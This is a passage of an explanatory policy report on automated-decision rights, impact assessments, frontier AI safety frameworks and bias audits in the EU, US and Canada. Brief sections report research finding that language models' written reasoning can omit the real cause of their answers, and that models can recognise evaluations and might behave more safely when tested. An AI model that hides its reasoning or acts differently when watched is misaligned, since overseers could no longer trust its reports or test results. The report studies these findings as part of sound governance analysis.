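The lender can now tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had been using 60 percent of her credit limits. This is more useful than a list of reasons, but it depends on choices she never sees. With a different measure of spread, the lender might have told her to stay in her job for two more years. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) also points out that a real-life action may change several inputs at once. If she takes a better-paid job to pay down her cards, her years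 in the current job fall to zero and she loses 40 points. The lender may also have changed the formula by the time she reapplies.

### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them and, at least for decisions covered by Article 22, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

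Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these articles entitle her to an explanation of her own case. Goodman and Flaxman asserted such a right in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), arguing that only recital 71, part of the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and that a recital creates no duties by itself. Legislators had also dropped stronger wording from an earlier draft. On this reading, the applicant could claim only a general description of how the system works. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights, including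 the right to contest the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this argument, the woman would have had no remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

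The judgment partly closes the loophole created by the word "solely", which dates from France's 1978 law. It leaves open how heavily a bank must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among several can argue that the article does not apply, although Colorado's test of material influence might cover the same decision.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A company cannot satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or a description of every computational step. Telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result may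 be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two interests.

Selbst and Powles's argument prevailed, at least for decisions under Article 22. The judgment is of little help to an applicant whose loan officer studied the score and the file before refusing. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening the contract exception, so that a lender could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision.

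### A secret score in Houston

American public employees have used the Constitution to challenge scores they could not check. The Houston school district evaluated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compares pupils' test results with a statistical prediction and attributes the difference to the teacher. The district used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. SAS kept the software secret, so the teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district also acknowledged that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's data, because that would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other scores.

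In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge let the teachers' claim of procedural due process go to trial, finding that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The judge did not order SAS to publish its code. A district could keep the code secret and stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to use unverifiable scores to terminate teachers.

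The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use. The ruling therefore protects people's chance to check a score but gives them little protection against a bad formula applied correctly. Our loan applicant could not bring such a claim because her lender is a private company.

### What starts in Colorado and California

Both states' rules on automated decisions give people new rights from 1 January 2027. The table lists the main duties, based on the text of Colorado's Act and Zweifel-Keegan's comparison.

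| Stage | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A prominent notice, which can be a link near the transaction | A fuller notice, at or before data collection, on how the system works and how to opt out |
| After the decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain account of the decision and the technology's role | On request, the system's purpose, parameters and output, and how the business used the output |
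| Wrong data | Correction of factual errors, but not of scores or predictions | A general correction right in the privacy law, which the automated decision rules do not mention |
| Avoiding automation | No opt-out in the Act | An opt-out, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
| Human review | On request after an adverse outcome, where "commercially reasonable" | An appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, if the business chooses this over an opt-out |

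One of California's exceptions covers hiring and admissions tools that only assess a candidate's ability and do so without unlawful discrimination.

California's rules list lending, but they might do little for our applicant because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial firms handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Colorado's Act covers several kinds of data that California exempts, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) expected Colorado's rules to influence AI policy more widely. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026), the Act's correction right applies despite the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exception in Colorado's own privacy law. Under that right, our applicant could have the wrongly recorded payment removed, but she could not demand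 that the lender change the 580 itself.

A loan applicant need not receive separate federal and state notices, because Colorado accepts the federal one if it also meets the state's requirements, such as telling her how to find out which system the lender used, who developed it and where her data came from. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the detailed rules, follows the older federal Regulation B in rejecting "internal standards or policies" as a reason. It would also require a deployer that relied on an inference or a risk score to disclose it and identify the data behind it. If a landlord doubled a deposit because software rated a tenant 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, the landlord would have to tell the tenant the rating and what it was based on. A deployer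 that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be breaking the law.

Business groups want less disclosure. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, objected to giving people their final scores on request, arguing that a score could help someone reverse-engineer the model. This is possible with the loan formula, since an applicant who knows her score, the cut-off and the counterfactual can work out that each percentage point of credit use lowers her score by one point. But she would need many more letters to reconstruct a realistic model, and the Act already lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The Act does not require the deployer to show the secret to a regulator before withholding it, as the EU Court's procedure does.

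Consumer groups consider the draft too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, commented on it with two other groups. EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified in October that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

Crenshaw also criticised the draft's rule on human review as more prescriptive than the statute, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The text from the Colorado General Assembly also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output".

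### Whether reviewers correct the software

Human review is the hardest of these requirements to meet. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who signs off on its results. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the tool.

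Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one built to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow both. In later interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

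Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, just as months of mostly accurate scores would give a loan officer reason to trust a credit scoring system.

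Not every experiment finds that people trust software too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared advice from an algorithm with identical advice from a human expert in three Dutch studies. The participants, including 1,345 civil servants in the last study, did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's. Reviewers may therefore defer too much to advice in general, and if so, warning them about computers will not solve the problem.

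People can also make decisions worse by overruling good advice. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when the human alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer knows something the software does not.

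An appeal can create that situation because the reviewer also hears from the applicant, who may bring new information such as a corrected credit file. Most of these experiments instead tested people who saw a recommendation while making a first decision. Data from American health insurance give a rough indication of how often appeals succeed. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the denials they reconsidered. Not all of those denials involved software, and people probably appeal their strongest cases. Still, the figures suggest that most people don't appeal, and that review can correct many mistakes for those who do.

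### When a general-purpose model reads the application

These rights depend on the decision, so a lender that replaced its formula with a general-purpose model would still have to send our applicant the letter and give accurate reasons. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a hiring tool would be unusable in Colorado under the draft rules if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for an individual output.

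A general-purpose model will readily write such reasons, but it generates them in the same way as any other text, so they may not reflect how it reached the output. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several models on hiring tasks with realistic details about the employer. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent between otherwise similar candidates. Their written reasoning gave no sign of this. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages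 are dated, but a lender still can't verify a reason by reading it.

The lender can instead test the reason by submitting the application 100 times as it stands, then 100 times with credit use changed from 80 to 60 percent, and comparing how often the model recommends refusal. Each version has to be submitted many times because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The test requires no access to the model's weights and produces the kind of information the EU Court accepted in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Testing is harder for a job application written in free text, because the tester could change any of thousands of words and has to guess which ones mattered.

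The test is also useless if the developer has updated the model since the decision. Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, and lists version identifiers as an example. The August draft also requires companies that build decision tools on another developer's language model to obtain that developer's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it to their customers. A version number helps only if the developer keeps the old model available, which these duties do not guarantee.

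Individual rights to notice, explanation and human review do little to help when a harm doesn't come from a decision about an individual. If a cyberattack forces a hospital to cancel operations, there is no decision about any one patient for the hospital to explain or a human reviewer to reconsider.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are a less clear case. In *The ADM moment*, Min argues that privacy law suits them better than AI statutes do, because AI statutes check a system when it enters the market, while privacy law applies again each time the system processes personal data. Min also argues that human involvement would still matter if software became more accurate than people, because privacy law's rules on automated decisions protect self-determination, whereas AI statutes use human oversight to catch errors. From 10 December 2026, Australia requires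 organisations to disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in significant decisions, and European data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for coordinated enforcement in 2027.

Privacy law may apply to each step an AI agent takes without giving the affected person a useful right. Suppose a lender's agent decides which applications to process first, asks some applicants for extra documents and schedules the calls. One applicant waits six weeks and loses the house she wanted to buy. Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and Colorado excludes routine scheduling and administrative routing unless they materially influence access to the service. The applicant would therefore have to show that the small steps together amounted to a significant decision. She could cite SCHUFA, in which the Court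 looked past the formal refusal to the earlier step that largely determined it, but that step was a single score. With an agent, she might have to reconstruct hundreds of steps from a log that only the lender holds.

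## Assessing risks before a system is used

An impact assessment requires an organisation to consider a system's likely harms before using it, whereas notice and appeal help people only after someone has made a decision about them. The counterpart for developers of frontier models is the safety framework, which sets out how they test a model for severe risks and act on the results.

### From dams to algorithms

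The idea comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency planning a large dam or highway must prepare an environmental impact statement that describes the effects and compares alternatives. It must publish a draft and respond to comments before it decides, but it may still choose the most damaging option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". But opponents can sue over a careless statement, and a court can halt the project until the agency corrects it. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality found that a full statement took four and a half years on average.

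The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, adapted the procedure for software. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues proposed that a public agency should:

1. assess a planned system's likely effects on fairness, justice and bias before acquiring it;
2. arrange for outside researchers to examine the system over time;
3. publish the assessment and the arrangements for researchers;
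4. invite public comments and answer them;
5. give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harm that the agency has failed to correct.

The agency would repeat the process at regular intervals. The 2019 European Parliament study recommended much the same. Outside research and the right to challenge matter most in this design because they still work when the agency is not fully candid about its own system.

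### How Canada scores a system

In 2019, Canada's federal government made an assessment mandatory for its departments. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which proposed the assessment tool, cited a May 2018 Ipsos poll in which only 28 percent of Canadians accepted the use of AI to implement policies such as those on who may immigrate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client.

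Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a home-repair grant. Its officials answer 65 questions about risk in six areas. The maximum scores below come from the current rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and the last column shows invented results for this example.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Grant system |
|---|---|---|---|
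| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 93 |

The raw score is 93 ÷ 169, or 55 percent of the maximum. The officials then answer 41 questions about mitigation, such as whom they consulted, whether the system keeps an audit trail and how they protect personal data. These are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of them, which takes 62 points, deducts 15 percent from its raw score:

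93 × 0.85 = 79.05, and 79.05 ÷ 169 = 46.8 percent.

Without the deduction the grant system is at Level III, and with it the system falls to Level II. The 2023 text of the directive attached these duties to the levels:

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
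| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the senior official who runs a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says that qualified experts must also review systems at Level II or above. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior-level accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

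If the department has 61 mitigation points, a person must make the final decision on each grant and the deputy head must approve the system. With 62 points, neither is required. The deduction rewards careful preparation, but it removes safeguards that might catch problems the preparation missed.

Adding up points also allows harmless features to offset grave ones. A system with the maximum points for decision and impact and none elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or 36 percent, which is only Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but severe consequences alone are not enough to put a system above Level II.

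The instructions for missing information are harder to justify. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so on the risk questions, a system looks safer when they know less about it. If officials didn't know answers worth nine of the grant system's 93 points, the system would score 84, or 49.7 percent, and be rated Level II without any deduction. Scoring unknown answers at the maximum would give departments a reason to find the missing information.

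### American bills and the European duty

In 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have extended assessments to large private companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have written the detailed rules, and each company would have decided whether to publish its own assessments. Sponsors introduced revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not passed any of them.

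The 2022 bill covered systems used in critical decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A company would have had to examine the process the software was replacing, consult affected people, test how well the system worked for different groups, and try to remove or reduce likely serious harms. It would also have had to send the FTC an annual summary, and the FTC would have put some of that information in a public repository. Requiring companies to examine the old process is sensible, because a biased formula may still treat applicants better than the loan officers it replaces.

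In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to any deployer that uses such a system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
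- the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its approval. A European bank that scored the loan applicant with 580 points would have to carry out this assessment, but a private company using the hiring tool usually would not, even though the Act also classes recruitment as high-risk. The Act originally set the duty to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these uses to December 2027 at the latest. Researchers have therefore had few assessments to study.

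### What assessments look like in practice

Canada's longer record shows gaps in both compliance and publication. The Globe and Mail reported in 2021 that the Department of National Defence had used two AI hiring services without completing the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

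Outsiders can't easily measure how many departments comply, because the directive applies only to systems that help decide something about a client. If a registered system has no published assessment, the department may have broken the rule, or the rule may not have applied. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 systems in the federal government's first AI register and found that departments used 86 percent of them internally.

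The published scores can also be misread. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine-learning system for employment insurance workload at Level I, with a raw score of 30 and no peer review or notice required. The maximum score on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire was 126 points in an earlier version and is now 169. A score of 40 was therefore 32 percent and Level II on the old scale, but is 24 percent and Level I on the new one. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warned that misinterpreting such scores can create new risks, especially if the tool lacks documentation and guidance.

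The quality of a risk assessment depends heavily on who does it, even when the legal duty is the same. A 2002 law requires American agencies to write privacy impact assessments. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan compared two agencies that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security took the assessment much more seriously than the State Department did, which Bamberger and Mulligan attributed partly to the expertise and standing of Homeland Security's privacy office.

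### Whether assessments become paperwork

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, expects that private companies will tend to treat impact assessments as a formality. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he reasons that only the developer has the information needed to assess a system, so the regulator must leave the company considerable discretion and rely on its good faith. Companies will use that discretion in line with their existing incentives. Their lawyers will want a document that reduces liability, which discourages engineers from writing down a suspected harm, and their managers will want one that does not delay the product.

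Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to vague laws against discrimination. The employers adopted policies, training and complaint procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of compliance even where discrimination continued. A company could similarly fill in every field of an impact assessment without changing the product, and later show the form to a judge as proof that it had taken care.

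Selbst nevertheless supports assessments, because they have two purposes and the second does not require full cooperation. The first is to make a company think about harms while it can still change the design cheaply. He expects this to be difficult in the short term. The second is to produce documents from which regulators can learn what companies test, what they overlook and which rules would be realistic. Even evasive documents help, since a regulator who reads 50 of them can see which tests nobody runs. He also thinks engineers may gradually treat assessments as part of their profession.

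This defence is persuasive only if someone outside the company can read the documents. The 2019 American bill would have let a company keep its assessments to itself. Canada's approach is stronger in this respect because it requires publication, despite the flaws in its scoring.

### The frontier counterpart

Canada's questionnaire includes a question about the decision the system will make or support, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no single answer to give. Wang, Barocas, Selbst and colleagues call the resulting problem the "framing trap", in which an evaluator examines the technology without the people and institutions that will use it. They consider this largely unavoidable when someone evaluates the model itself.

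Safety frameworks reduce the problem by covering only a few kinds of severe harm. For example, a developer can ask whether a model would help anyone build a biological weapon, whatever its other uses. A typical framework has five steps:

1. **Name the severe risks.** Most frameworks include biological and chemical weapons and large cyberattacks, and many include models that escape human control.
2. **Set capability thresholds.** The developer describes the ability that would make stronger safeguards necessary.
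3. **Test.** Staff and outside experts examine whether the model has that ability or is close to it.
4. **Apply safeguards.** These include filters that block dangerous answers and security that makes the model's weights harder to steal.
5. **Decide.** Managers release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how the steps fit together. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model with the stronger safeguards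 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had.

A Canadian department that does not know an answer must choose the lowest score. Anthropic instead treated its doubt as a reason for caution, though it did so under a rule that it had written and could change.

### From company policy to state law

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks too.

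Companies have since loosened some of these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but dropped that pledge in February 2026, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Competition makes such changes understandable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. It also makes a voluntary promise least reliable when keeping it would most hurt the company's business.

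The frameworks also fell short of the standards of older industries. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues rated 12 of them against 65 criteria that drew on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria reflect the raters' view of good practice, and a framework with a low score may still prevent harm, but the ratings suggest that many companies had left important steps vague.

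California made publication a legal duty with SB 53. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their report. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the new bill "much narrower" and described its approach as very light-touch, with transparency as the main tool.

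AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing risks. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from using a model internally. The developer must review the framework each year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years.

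New York and Illinois have copied most of this:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Wording of the duty | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject | Describe how it "approaches" each subject |

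The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York dates. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the duties to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor, which begin a year later. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported.

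New York also weakened its law before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such ban. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law also has lower fines than the original proposal.

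All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft of June 2026 left out the words "single incident", so it might cover such a series.

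### Who sets the threshold and who can refuse

The two instruments follow a similar order, but they give power to different people.

| Step | Canada's impact assessment | Safety framework under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One system for one kind of decision | A model with many possible uses |
| Harms | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | Mass casualties or extreme property damage |
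| Threshold | The government sets the score for each level | The developer sets its own capability thresholds |
| Evidence | Officials' answers about the system, with separate tests for bias | Capability tests, trials with volunteers and expert judgement |
| Safeguards | The directive lists them by level | The developer chooses them |
| Final decision | The department, with higher approval at Levels III and IV | The developer |

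Suppose two developers run the same trial, and each finds that its model makes novices two and a half times as successful at planning an attack. If one has promised stronger safeguards at twice the normal success rate and the other at five times, the first must add safeguards, while the second may release its model as it is. Both have followed their own frameworks, as the state laws require.

In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes published promises enforceable, but gives companies a reason to promise less. The kind of lawyers Selbst describes would advise a developer to replace "we will delay release" with "we will consider appropriate measures". The duty to justify material changes discourages such weakening a little, since journalists and competitors can compare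 the two versions. A legislature could limit it more by setting minimum thresholds, though it would have to revise them as testing improved.

Canada gives someone above the project team the power to reject a system. A deputy head can reject a Level III system and the Treasury Board can reject a Level IV one, although both are part of the government that wants to use it. Under these laws, no official in California, New York or Illinois has to approve a model. In Illinois, an outside auditor will check compliance with the duties starting in 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives the auditor no power to stop a release.

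A lender can support its assessment with records of thousands of past loans, but a frontier developer has no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics, so it relies on substitutes. Written tests show whether a model can supply dangerous facts, trials with volunteers show whether it helps people complete one step of an attack, and experts estimate how much that step matters. Each of these methods can mislead. For example, a trial can overstate the danger because a volunteer with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory, and a tester may understate it by giving the model poor instructions or too little time.

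Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A model that can tell the difference might behave more safely in tests than in use.

The evidence a developer needs also changes as its models improve. While a model clearly cannot help with a weapon, its failure on a test of that ability is a fairly good argument for release. Once the model may have that ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, usually by asking experts to try to defeat them. None of the three state laws sets a minimum time for the experts' attempts or a maximum number of attacks that may succeed.

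## Auditing decision systems for discrimination

Organisations usually write their own impact assessments, whereas an outsider carries out an audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that the public gives little credit to companies' internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotion. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

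### The impact ratio

The audit's calculation comes from employment law. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that an employer may break the law by using a test that treats everyone alike but screens out one race more than another, unless the test relates to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In 1978 the federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law adopted the four-fifths guideline, under which they generally treat a group's selection rate as "evidence of adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is only a rule of thumb. A court can find discrimination even when the ratio is above four-fifths, or find none when it is below.

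For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths. If the tool had selected three more women, the ratio would have been 0.80.

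Many tools give each applicant a score instead. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula. The median is convenient because employers choose different cut-offs, but it can hide a large disparity among the top scores. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54 percent of men and 46 percent of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score above a cut-off that 10 percent of men pass, about 6.9 percent of women pass and the ratio is 0.69, but the published ratio would still be 0.85.

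Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio of 0.75 can easily arise by chance. If a tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the difference is one person. Even in the larger example, a tool that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about 5 percent of the time. The federal guideline allows for this by giving less weight to differences based on small numbers. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids erratic figures but excludes the smallest groups from the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that employers had omitted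 a fifth of the ratios in published reports for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Applicants also often decline to state their race or sex. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. In our example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5 percent, and the ratio would be 0.56. If it selected them all, the rate would be 47.5 percent and the ratio 1.19. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits that disclosed the number of missing records, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others,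 the share fell to 28 percent.

The ratio also does not show whether the tool measures anything useful. Choosing applicants by lottery would give a ratio near 1 without identifying who can do the job. A warehouse that requires a forklift licence might have a ratio of 0.5 and a good reason for the requirement. Under federal law, an employer can defend a disparity by showing that the requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The New York audit does not assess whether a requirement is justified or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

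Finally, the ratio does not show which decisions were mistakes. Of the 105 women the tool rejected, perhaps 20 would have been good employees, or perhaps 80. The employer seldom finds out because it never sees them work. Courts have better data because officials can later check whether a defendant they released was arrested again.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

In a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

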